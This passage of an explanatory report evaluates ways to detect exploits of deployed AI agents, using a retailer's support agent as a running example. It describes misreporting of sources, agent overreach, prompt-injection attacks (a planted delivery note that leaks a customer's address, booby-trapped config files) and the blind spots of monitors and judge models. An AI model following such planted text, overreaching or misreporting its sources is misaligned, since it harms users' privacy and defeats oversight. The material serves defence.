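| Mistral-7B | 14% | 6% | 5–7% |
| Llama3-8B | 33% | 10% | 6–8% |

The three other defences in the comparison missed at least 88% of the database attacks. However, the models are old, and the best completed only about 40% of the database tasks. At a false-alarm rate of 5–10%, running ReAgent on all the support agent's sessions would flag 100 to 200 harmless ones a day. Writes other than ticket replies should be very rare, so the retailer could run ReAgent only on those.

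The study didn't test indirect prompt injection. An agent that follows planted instructions may write a plan that matches them, so comparing the plan with the SQL would show no mismatch. Comparing the inferred instruction with the user's request might expose the attack, but ReAgent does this only after the task, when the rows are already gone. ReAgent also struggles with harmful actions that fit the request. In a shopping test, the backdoor made the agent choose Adidas whenever a user asked for sneakers, which technically satisfied the instruction.

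### Alerting afterwards or holding for approval

A company can let a write run and alert someone if it looks wrong, or hold it until a person or program approves it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that scans the arguments of each tool call and then allows, blocks or holds the call. If the gateway holds a call, the agent pauses for up to five minutes while a reviewer reads the full arguments and why the gateway flagged it.

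In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, adding about 8 milliseconds per call. The six were SQL queries whose use of `OR` resembled SQL injection. The researchers assembled the attacks from known techniques and acknowledge that new variants may get through. AEGIS also can't stop someone who uses stolen credentials without going through the agent.

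Holding every write for review would take the retailer too much time. At 30 seconds for each of the 2,000 daily replies, reviewers would spend almost 17 hours a day on them. They would also get used to approving everything, which Supabase warns about.

People rely less on approval as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Interrupting can work during a long coding task, but it wouldn't have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database.

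A program can do some of the reviewing. Cursor uses a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action before it runs. Sandboxes and lists of permitted commands already cover many actions, so only a small share reach the classifier. Its decisions on the same case can vary, and Cursor's engineers looked for cases that it allowed six times and blocked four times.

For database writes, the host can also use a transaction, which lets it run a statement provisionally and then keep or cancel the change. If an `UPDATE` meant for one order changed 480,000, the host could cancel it and show the number to a reviewer. It should cancel before the reviewer responds, because an open transaction can block other programs from changing the same rows. Some databases can't cancel a `DROP TABLE` this way, and a transaction can't undo an email or an API call to a hosting company.

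The retailer could hold all deletions, permission changes and prompt changes, since its support agent shouldn't need any of them. It could let ordinary replies go out immediately and investigate unusual ones afterwards. But it needs to check replies containing private data before they go out, because deleting a message doesn't help once an outsider has read it.

One option is to hold for review any reply that is longer than 5 kilobytes or contains something resembling a password or token. This would have stopped the reply in session 1174 if the reviewer had read all of it, not just the part that fitted on the screen. It wouldn't stop a short reply containing one neighbour's address unless the host also checked whose address it was.

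## Suspicious sequences of calls and flows of data

An exploit can consist entirely of calls that look normal. Suppose the retailer has replaced `run_query` with three narrower tools that let its support agent fetch one order, fetch one customer's record or reply to a ticket. Customer 31407 wants the home address of customer 20881. He orders her a gift to collect from a shop, and in the delivery note he tells the agent to copy the recipient's address into ticket 5519, which he opened. When she asks where her parcel is, the agent makes three calls.

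| Call | Why it looks normal | What it does for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` for order 77120 | She asked about this order | Puts his note in the prompt |
| `get_customer` for customer 20881 | The agent often checks addresses | Puts her address in the prompt |
| `send_reply` on ticket 5519 | He has an open ticket | Gives him her address |

No limit on rows, customers or message length would flag this session, because the agent reads one order and one customer's record and writes one short reply. To detect the exploit, a monitor has to connect the calls in which the agent reads one person's text, reads another person's data, and then writes to the first person.

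### Why the combination is dangerous

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, all at once. An attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can make it fetch the private data and send it to them. Even loading an image can send data out, because the agent can hide stolen data in the image's web address. A single tool server can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

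Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of the three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It recommends supervision for an agent that needs all three. Meta counts any change of state as the third property, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes records without sending anything.

Most of the well-known attacks of this kind are still demonstrations by researchers, according to an article in SC Media from the security company Sophos. The article also cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

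The combination is a poor alarm for the support agent, because nearly every session includes a customer's message, a customer's data and a reply. Checking the order of the calls doesn't help much. Meta describes an attack as a chain from untrusted text to private data to an outgoing message, but the first two steps can come in either order. The agent could fetch the address before reading the note, and the address would still be in the prompt when it sent the message.

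The baseline would catch the attack above because it checks that replies go to the requesting customer's own ticket. That rule is easy to write because the agent has one way to send data out and every ticket has an owner. An agent with 50 tools would need many such rules, and someone would have to think of each one. Researchers have therefore tried to use past sessions to learn how calls normally connect.

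### How TraceAegis learns the usual order

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from traces. A trace is the ordered list of tool calls in a session, with their arguments and results. Because an agent may do the same work in a different order, the detector first determines which differences in order matter, rather than flagging every trace that doesn't match a stored one.

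Suppose the support agent has produced two normal traces:

- `get_order` → `get_customer` → `send_reply`
- `get_customer` → `get_order` → `send_reply`

TraceAegis initially sets each tool's level to the earliest position at which the tool appears in any trace. Here, `get_order` and `get_customer` both start at level 1 and `send_reply` at level 3. TraceAegis then closes gaps between levels, so `send_reply` moves from level 3 to level 2 because it comes straight after a tool at level 1. Whenever a tool's level changes, TraceAegis rechecks every trace that contains the tool, and it stops when no levels change.

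Tools on the same level count as interchangeable, so TraceAegis splits each trace into shorter paths that contain one tool from each level. The researchers call these paths execution units. Both traces above produce the same two units:

- `get_order` → `send_reply`
- `get_customer` → `send_reply`

For its structural check, TraceAegis splits each new trace in the same way and checks whether each unit has appeared before. A session that only fetches a customer's record and replies would pass, even though neither past trace looked like that. A session that exports a table would fail because the export tool appears in no known unit.

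The attack on customer 20881 passes the structural check because its trace is identical to the first normal one. TraceAegis then runs a semantic check, comparing the content of the calls with rules that a language model has drawn from past sessions. In the researchers' medical example, one past unit links knee pain to an orthopaedics referral, and another does the same for arm pain. The model merges them into a rule that either symptom can lead to orthopaedics. If a new trace sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the model should find that no rule fits.

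A useful rule for the support agent would be that the reply goes to the customer whose record the agent fetched. TraceAegis might not learn this rule, because the model that merges the rules keeps conditions that appear in most examples and could reduce this one to "reply to a customer". TraceAegis also works from gateway records, which may not show who opened the session. Under the instructions for the final comparison, two sets of conditions pass if at least one pair of items is similar, and extra items are allowed, which could help an attacker who adds a theft to a legitimate task.

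### What the tests of TraceAegis found

The researchers built two agents for their test. One reads a patient's symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches those departments' checklists. The other routes purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent they collected 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained an unfamiliar sequence, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

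With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had an F1 score of about 0.96 on the clinic agent and 0.93 on the purchasing agent. F1 combines precision with the share of abnormal traces that the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. These scores match the paper's detailed results, but its introduction swaps them.

| Result with DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.965 | 0.932 |
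| Unfamiliar sequences missed | 9 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Familiar sequences with wrong content missed | 2 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| Harmless traces flagged | About 10 of 300 | About 21 of 300 |

The last row is an estimate from the published precision and accuracy, which imply that the test used about 300 of the 1,300 benign traces. TraceAegis presumably learned its rules from the other 1,000. At these rates, it would flag 67 to 140 harmless sessions a day at the retailer.

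The semantic check depends heavily on the choice of model. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis still caught every unfamiliar sequence in the purchasing test but missed 86 of the 150 traces with wrong content. Splitting the traces into units also made a large difference. Without that step, TraceAegis's score with DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic test fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the model merged visits to several departments into one confused rule. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 when asked to judge the clinic traces without TraceAegis.

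These scores are weak evidence about detecting the theft of one customer's address. The traces with wrong content contain misrouted patients and purchase requests, which are errors whether or not an attacker caused them. No published example in that group shows an agent sending correct data to the wrong person.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, in an exercise where an internal team attacked the company's own agent. The agent looked for software vulnerabilities in five steps: it collected context, prepared it, analysed the code, checked the running program and wrote a report. The attackers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. When the agent fetched the file, it changed its settings and wrote the report before checking the running program. In another version, the file replaced a normal web link with a script that opened an outside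 connection.

TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences that the team created, or 94.3%. It also found 14 plainly malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test. The agent's steps nearly always came in the same order, so swapping two of them was easy to spot. A support agent that can fetch records in any order has far fewer regular patterns for the structural check to use.

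### Tracing where each value came from

Agent-Sentry, a system published in 2026, checks the origin of the values in a call as well as the order of the calls. This record of origins is called provenance. In the attack on customer 20881, the provenance looks like this:

| Call | Argument | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Order number | 77120 | Her message |
| `get_customer` | Customer number | 20881 | The order |
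| `send_reply` | Ticket number | 5519 | The delivery note |
| `send_reply` | Text | Her address | Her customer record |

Agent-Sentry stores this as a graph. The user's request and each tool call are points, and an arrow runs from the source of a value to the call that uses it. In a normal session, the ticket number would come from the ticket the customer opened, but here it comes from text that another customer wrote.

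Checking destinations against an approved list can't reveal this difference. In one of the developers' examples, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and planted text makes it email a woman called Lily instead. Other users write to Lily for good reasons, so her address has to be on the list. Ticket 5519 has to be on it too, because the agent should reply there when customer 31407 asks a question.

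Agent-Sentry checks only actions, meaning calls that change something or send something out. It would let the agent read the note and the address, and would then run up to three checks on the reply before the agent sends it.

A structural classifier checks the graph first. The developers built two versions. One uses gradient-boosted trees, a standard technique that adds up the results of many small decision trees. It estimates the probability that an action is malicious from 17 numbers, including how many calls came before the action, how many sensitive arguments came from untrusted sources and how many appear in the user's request. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher, and otherwise passes it to the next check.

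The other version combines eleven hand-written tests. One gives a warning when an argument comes from a tool that has never supplied it before, and another gives a confirmation when every sensitive value appears in the user's request. A single test is too unreliable to act on, so the developers searched labelled traces for combinations that occurred only in attacks or only in harmless actions. Both versions therefore need examples of attacks, whereas TraceAegis learns from normal traces alone.

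The next check uses an allowlist of argument values from harmless sessions, such as known recipients and account numbers. A match can clear an uncertain action. The list leaves out free text because message bodies differ every time, and the retailer's ticket numbers also change too often for it to help. It would be more useful for an agent that pays the same 40 suppliers each month.

If the action is still uncertain, a language model judges it using the user's request, the action, the source of each argument and short excerpts from untrusted sources. The model decides whether a value came from ordinary content, such as the account number on a bill, or from a passage giving orders to the agent. With the tree-based classifier, 3.1% of decisions reached this model, compared with 31% with the hand-written tests. Each judgement took 1.2 seconds on average, while the other checks together took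 less than a hundredth of a second per session.

### The benchmarks behind the 94.3%

The developers tested Agent-Sentry on two public benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates settings where an agent works with data that an attacker may have altered.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
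| Slack messages | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a banking case, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, but an attacker has planted instructions to send them as much money as possible. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts for whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model for this check because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model grading the test.

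The other benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), adds agents for GitHub, shopping and daily life. Its tasks are open-ended, so an agent has to change its plan as it learns more.

The developers replayed recorded sessions through Agent-Sentry instead of running the agents again. They counted an attack only if the agent had done what the attacker wanted. On these two benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the successful injections. It allowed 95.1% of harmless sessions according to the abstract and main results table, or 95.4% according to the introduction and a more detailed table.

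The more important caveat is that the developers tested the system on the same sessions from which it had learned its rules and allowlist. They did this to compare it fairly with two other defences, whose policies people had written with full knowledge of the benchmarks. They also published tests on sessions it had not learned from.

The two benchmarks contain only 126 harmless sessions and 544 attacks, so the developers built a larger collection. They used a language model to generate tasks for the same seven agents and kept 757 that the agents could complete. They added 3,734 rewordings because an agent may take different steps when a user phrases a request differently. For the attacks, they reused the goals from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The collection has 3,299 harmless sessions and 2,081 successful attacks.

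| Source of the learned rules | Tested on | Classifier | Harmless sessions allowed | Injections blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same sessions | Hand-written tests | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Held-back sessions | Hand-written tests | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Larger collection | Held-back sessions from it | Hand-written tests | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Larger collection | Held-back sessions from it | Trees | 96.4% | 96.8% |
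| Larger collection | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Hand-written tests | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Larger collection | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Trees | 64.4% | 90.9% |

The share of attacks blocked stays above 90% throughout, but the share of harmless sessions allowed falls sharply when the sessions differ from those used for learning. The numbers for individual agents are imprecise. The shopping agent has 11 harmless sessions in the public benchmarks, so one session changes its rate by nine percentage points.

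The full system's main advantage over the judge alone may be speed. On the larger collection, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as well as the full system. However, its results depended heavily on its prompt. With a simpler prompt, it allowed only 82.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 75.5% of attacks, so the developers prefer to use the judge as little as possible.

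### Legitimate sequences that are new

The last two rows of the table give some idea of what would happen when an agent starts doing new but legitimate work. The two collections had the same agents and tools and differed only in the requests and the routes the agents took. In the larger collection, users usually named at least one important detail, such as the recipient's account number. In AgentDojo, they often wrote something like "pay the bill in this file" and left the agent to find all the details there. The tree-based classifier had learned to treat values from files as suspicious, so it blocked many of these sessions.

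If the version with hand-written tests did as badly on the support agent, it would block about 420 of the 2,000 attack-free sessions each day. The retailer could avoid much of this by learning from its own sessions first and raising alerts instead of blocking sessions. It would still get many false alarms whenever customers started asking for something new, such as help with a product recall.

TraceAegis has a similar weakness. If the retailer adds a tool that checks for recalls, every trace that includes the tool fails the structural check until someone adds examples. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* also objects that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each kind of work.

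Adding an unusual trace can also make TraceAegis less sensitive. Suppose the support agent once tells a customer "we're looking into it" before it fetches any records. `send_reply` has now appeared first, so it moves up to level 1 with the other two tools. All three become interchangeable, and every execution unit shrinks to a single call. The structural check can still detect an unfamiliar tool, but it can no longer detect whether the agent read data before or after it replied. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned, so the retailer would have to remove the trace and rebuild the levels.

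A new sequence of calls may also be an error by the agent. *TrajAD* (2026), which describes a method for finding the step at which an agent went wrong, lists endless loops, invented arguments and redundant calls among the common anomalies. These can differ from learned sequences as clearly as an attack does.

Instructions in untrusted text can be legitimate. *StepGuard* (2026) points out that some AgentDyn tasks include helpful instructions from third parties. For example, a retailer's agent should probably pass on a customer's note that says "leave the parcel with the neighbour at number 12", even though the instruction comes from outside the retailer. Agent-Sentry's judge looks for passages that give orders, so it has to distinguish this note from one that asks for somebody's address.

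### How closely synthetic traces resemble production

All the benchmark traces come from test agents working with invented data, and the way researchers selected them probably makes detection easier. Agent-Sentry's developers kept a harmless session only if the agent completed its task, and an attack only if the attacker reached the goal. A monitor for the support agent also has to process misunderstood questions, failed calls and attacks that stop halfway. A confused but harmless session may look more like an attack than any harmless session in the test.

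The attacks are also less varied than their number suggests. The developers paired the same attackers' goals with many user tasks, so the classifier almost certainly trained on goals that appeared again in the test. They did keep rewordings of the same user task together when they divided the larger collection, so the classifier didn't train on near-copies of the test tasks. The wording of the attack mattered less, as Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three phrasings of the planted text.

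A detector might catch some attacks in the TraceAegis benchmark by counting calls. Harmless clinic traces contain 4.67 calls on average, compared with 3.41 for the unfamiliar sequences and 6.63 for the traces with wrong content. Counting calls would not catch an attacker who steals one address in three ordinary calls.

Abbasi and colleagues found that some tests of other detectors took harmless traces from one collection and attacks from another. A detector can do well on such a test by recognising which collection a trace came from, without learning to detect attacks. TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry avoid this problem because their harmless and malicious traces come from the same agents. Detectors trained on synthetic traces can still raise many false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites one, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7%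 of harmless data.

The retailer can measure false alarms on its own traffic by running a detector silently for a few weeks and having staff review a sample of what it flags. Missed attacks are harder to measure this way because the retailer doesn't know which sessions contain them. It could plant harmless test instructions in a few order notes, as the team at the technology company did, and count how many the detector finds.

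### When the agent reports its own sources

Agent-Sentry gets much of its provenance data from the model that runs the agent. For each argument, the model reports which earlier call supplied the value and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. A model that has followed planted instructions may report the wrong source, either by mistake or because the instructions told it to. In the attack on customer 20881, it could list her message as the source of ticket number 5519.

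Agent-Sentry also checks the model's reports by searching for the value in the text of the claimed source and in earlier untrusted results. It would find 5519 in the delivery note and not in her message, so the false claim wouldn't help the attacker. The search works well for numbers and addresses that the agent copies exactly, but it can't establish the source of a summary or of a value that the agent has translated or calculated. The developers acknowledge that their checks reduce the dependence on the model's reports without removing it.

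The retailer could have its host record the sources instead, since the host handles every tool result before the model does. The host should label individual columns, because `get_order` returns both an order status that the retailer wrote and a delivery note that a stranger typed. Agent-Sentry labels whole tools as trusted or untrusted. If the retailer labeled all of `get_order` as untrusted, ordinary order details would look suspicious whenever the agent used them. Agent-Sentry had this problem with its shopping agent, which often took legitimate values from untrusted product pages. With the tree-based classifier, 15% of the shopping agent's decisions went to the judge, and the system still blocked 6.3% of the agent's harmless sessions.

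Even accurate provenance may not show the attacker's influence. Suppose the delivery note tells the agent to reply on "the buyer's latest ticket" instead of naming ticket 5519. The agent then gets the ticket number from the retailer's own database, which is a trusted source. Agent-Sentry counts how many untrusted sources a value has passed through in a row, and a trusted lookup resets that count to zero. The graph would then show a ticket number from the database and an address from a customer record, although the attacker chose both. The baseline's check on ticket ownership would still flag the reply, because ticket 5519 doesn't belong to the customer who asked about the parcel.

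## Checking whether a call serves the user's request

The retailer's rule about ticket ownership works because someone thought of it in advance. A more general check is whether each call, given the user's request and the session so far, serves the task the company deployed the agent for.

How often an agent makes a certain kind of call doesn't show whether a particular call serves the user's request. Suppose a customer asks why the website wouldn't sell her a bottle of whisky, and the support agent reads her date of birth. A comparison with the baseline would flag this because the agent has never done it before, but the agent can't answer her otherwise. Now suppose a man asks whether his parcel has left the warehouse, and the agent fetches his neighbour's address. The agent has no reason to do this, but the comparison would miss it because the agent fetches customers' addresses all day.

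### How strictly to read a request

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal version of the test. A language model extracts the instructions in the user's messages, the agent's plans and the tool results. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each planned step or tool call contributes to each thing the user asked for. The system flags a step or call only if its scores add up to zero. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 48% to 2%. The agent also completed 70% of the users' tasks while under attack, up from 50%.

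A threshold of zero is lenient, because an attacker's call needs only a slight connection to the user's request to pass. Anthropic uses a stricter test in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a judge model can approve or block actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge must decide whether the user authorised the action, and that a connection to the user's goal isn't enough. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The judge would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

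This strictness suits deletions, but it would stop a support agent from looking up things the customer never mentioned. *MetaPermit (2026)*, which describes an access-control system for agents, uses four grades instead. Here they are for a customer who asks where her parcel is:

| Grade | Meaning | Call by the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does what the user asked | Reads the delivery status of her order |
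| Prerequisite | Necessary for the direct call | Finds her order number |
| Supporting | Useful but not essential | Checks whether the depot has delays |
| Misaligned | Irrelevant to the request | Reads another customer's address |

The retailer could allow the first two and permit supporting calls only if they don't read other customers' data.

MetaPermit grades the input to a tool separately from the choice of tool, because an attack may change only the input. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Planted text substitutes another account but leaves the tool and the amount correct. In ToolFence, a model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions lists the tools the agent may use and where each argument must come from. Ordinary code checks every call against this list. If the agent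 needs a step that the list omits, such as searching a drive for a file the user wants to attach, a separate model decides whether to add it. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell by two percentage points.

Microsoft offers a ready-made check called Task Adherence. In its customer-support example, a customer asks how much data she has used this month and the agent plans to call `change_data_plan()`. The service returns a warning with a reason, and the developer can block the call or pass it to a person. This mismatch is easy to spot because the customer asked for information and the agent is about to change her plan. When the proper and improper calls would both read data with the same tool, the judge has to know whose record the agent is reading.

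### Screening every session, then examining a few

Capable models are slow and expensive to run on every call, so companies screen every session with a quick, cheap check and examine flagged sessions with a stronger model. The first stage should flag anything doubtful, because a session it passes doesn't reach the second. The second stage can take longer and use company policies, the tools' source code and records of what the user is authorized to do.

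Suppose the first stage flags the session in which the support agent sent customer 20881's address to ticket 5519. The second stage could read the retailer's policy on sharing addresses, and read the code of `send_reply` to see whether the tool checks who owns a ticket. It could also look up whether security staff had permission to run a test that day.

The second stage removes many false alarms but also dismisses some real problems. Anthropic measured both effects in Claude Code.

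| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach by the agent missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At these false-alarm rates, the support agent, which makes 10,000 calls a day, would have 850 calls wrongly blocked each day with one stage and 40 with two. Both of Anthropic's stages use the same model and input, but only the second reasons before it answers. The table therefore doesn't show how much a stronger model with company context would help.

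A judge with a 17% miss rate may still catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the judge blocked 89%. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

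The first stage can also consist of rules. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, 2026) used rules to choose which actions a model should examine. This cut model checks from 8.15 to 2.33 per run, but the share of harmful behaviour detected fell from 81.5% to 72.8%.

### Uber's detector

ADR, a monitoring system by Li and colleagues, uses this design. It ran at Uber for more than ten months on over 7,200 machines, eventually processing over 10,000 sessions a day. In the published tests, GPT-4o screened each session and was told to flag anything that wasn't clearly harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 then examined the flagged sessions and could look up the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies. Another component generates attacks before deployment and adds the successful ones to the guidance for the second stage.

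The researchers built a benchmark of 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. ADR detected 28 of the attacks, or 67%, with no false alarms. Three other detectors, which the researchers adapted to the benchmark themselves, caught between 8 and 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. ADR's results varied by the type of attack:

| Attacker's aim | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Get in and run malicious actions | 13 of 19 |
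| Abuse the agent's permissions | 1 of 5 |
| Evade security controls | 5 of 5 |
| Corrupt data or the agent's reasoning | 5 of 9 |
| Disrupt or exhaust services | 4 of 4 |

Permission abuse is the type of attack closest to stealing data through the support agent, and ADR missed four of those five attacks. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the overall figure of 67% is probably too optimistic for the retailer.

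On AgentDojo, ADR detected all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on the 55 harmless tasks. That is a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, or about 110 sessions a day at the retailer. ADR raised no false alarms on the other benchmark's 260 harmless tasks, but that doesn't rule out a problem, since a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have about a 7% chance of the same result.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed. Without the source code, ADR detected only 57% of attacks, because many of them involved malicious or altered tools. Removing the policies made almost no difference, which the researchers think is because most of their attacks broke obvious security rules. But if a customer asks for a neighbour's address, the judge may need the retailer's policy to recognise the request as improper.

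Sending every task straight to the second stage raised detection to about 80% but produced two false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. The cost rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents per task, or from $48 to $62 a day for 2,000 sessions, so the retailer could afford to skip the first stage. The false alarms would matter more, because at that rate staff would have about 15 extra sessions to investigate each day.

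Reviewers judged 34% of ADR's alerts in production to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were accurate but flagged harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as those in which an agent analysed a large codebase.

Many of ADR's confirmed findings were exposed credentials. It found hundreds of passwords, keys and similar secrets that employees' sessions had sent outside the company. Finding such secrets doesn't always require a judge. When Uber later scanned prompts for text resembling secrets, without a language model, 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged were real. ADR also detected a staged attack in which a ticket with hidden instructions made a coding agent send out credentials, but Li and colleagues report that attacks other than leaks were extremely rare in real use. The production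 results therefore provide little evidence of how often ADR would catch someone exploiting an agent.

### Snowflake's trials

The alerts about Uber's security testers show why a judge needs information about what each user is authorised to do. In October 2026, the data storage company Snowflake described trials of Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, a two-stage detector that takes this into account. It looks for agents that exceed a legitimate goal and for users who deliberately direct an agent towards harm. It removes access keys and user identities from each trajectory, Snowflake's term for the record of an agent's steps. A lightweight model screens the trajectories, and a stronger one examines those it flags, using context such as people's roles and the authorised scope of their work.

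| Setting | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security testers, over three weeks | About 6,000 sessions | Every tester looked risky at first, but none after the detector considered authorised scope |
| Engineering staff | About 12,000 trajectories | Three people flagged, one rogue-agent event confirmed |
| Production use inside Snowflake | About 18,000 trajectories a day | Under 0.2% flagged |

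In the confirmed event, an agent terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary software development that resembled mapping a network. In production, a flag rate of 0.2% would mean 36 flagged trajectories a day.

These results are better evidence about false alarms than about missed exploits. The testers had permission for what they did, so the right number of alerts was probably zero, and a detector that never raised an alert would have done equally well on their activity. For the trials, Snowflake also had three reasoning models review every trace, including those the detector had not flagged, and sent disagreements to human reviewers, but it published no miss rate from this review.

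Considering authorised scope can also cause the detector to miss attacks. For example, if an attacker steals a security tester's account, the detector may dismiss the attacker's activity as testing. The record should therefore name the systems the tester may attack and the dates of the test, so that the judge can flag anything else.

Both companies assessed their own systems. Uber has released its benchmark and code, so other researchers can repeat part of the work. Snowflake has published neither, and it plans to offer the detector to customers as part of its Cortex AI Gateway.

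### When the judge reads the attacker's text

A judge that reads the whole session also reads any instructions planted in it. Because the judge is a language model like the agent, the same planted text could convince both that a call is part of the job. The main concern is now text that looks legitimate, rather than obvious commands to ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI gives an example that reads like an ordinary email from a colleague, following up on a meeting and listing some action items.

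One response is to restrict what the judge reads. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a judge that sees only metadata about the browser agent's next action and no unfiltered web content. Anthropic's judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the judge to approve an action. When its engineers restored the tool results and explanations, the judge caught less overreach. The judge missed the least overreach when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

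The restriction prevents the judge from telling where the agent got a value. In the attack on customer 20881, a judge like Anthropic's would see her question about the parcel, the three calls and the text of the reply. It wouldn't see the delivery note, so the note couldn't persuade it. But it also wouldn't know what the number 5519 meant, and it might see nothing wrong with sending a customer's own address in reply to her question.

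The retailer's host could solve this by giving the judge a fact from its own database, that ticket 5519 belongs to customer 31407. The judge could then detect the mismatch without reading anything he wrote. After the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's judge with synthetic attacks, Anthropic also gave its judge more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

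Some hostile text will still reach the judge. A hijacked agent can copy the attacker's words into a call's arguments, which the judge has to read. In customer support, the attacker may have written the user's message, which the judge also needs.

### Requests that justify too much

*AgentTracer (2026)*, which describes a system for tracing planted instructions, notes that it is hard to check calls against users' requests because the requests usually give a broad goal without details. If a customer writes "please sort out my order", the support agent could reasonably refund it, change the address or contact the recipient, so an attacker who wants one of these actions only has to plant the suggestion.

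A request can even let someone other than the user choose the agent's tasks. Jia and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete the items on a to-do list. The agent learns the tasks only when a tool returns the list, so anyone who can edit the list can add a task. OpenAI advises users against instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent.

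In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised that an action was dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

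Before the agent changes anything, the retailer can have it ask the customer to confirm the exact change. Confirming every read would be tedious, so the retailer could instead set a limit on reads that a vague request can't widen. A customer's request to sort out her order might justify reading any of her own records, but never another customer's.

### When the user is the attacker

The test is weakest against malicious users, because the agent's calls match what they asked for. To flag a customer's request for his neighbour's address, the judge needs a policy from the retailer, such as a rule that the agent may give customers only their own addresses. Anthropic has a similar rule that its judge should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even at the user's request.

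A malicious user can also split the request into harmless-looking parts. He might ask whether a parcel for his neighbour has arrived, then which street the driver went to, then which house number. The judge has to consider the answers together, including those from different sessions if the user opens a new ticket for each question.

A false story is harder to detect. Suppose the retailer lets carers manage orders for people who can't do it themselves, and the user falsely claims to be his neighbour's carer. The call matches both his request and the policy, and nothing in the session shows that he is lying, so the retailer would have to ask the neighbour.

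## How much an alert proves, and how to respond to it

The chance that a flagged session involved a real exploit depends on how common exploits are as well as how good the detector is. If exploits are rare, most of the sessions a good detector flags will still be harmless. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

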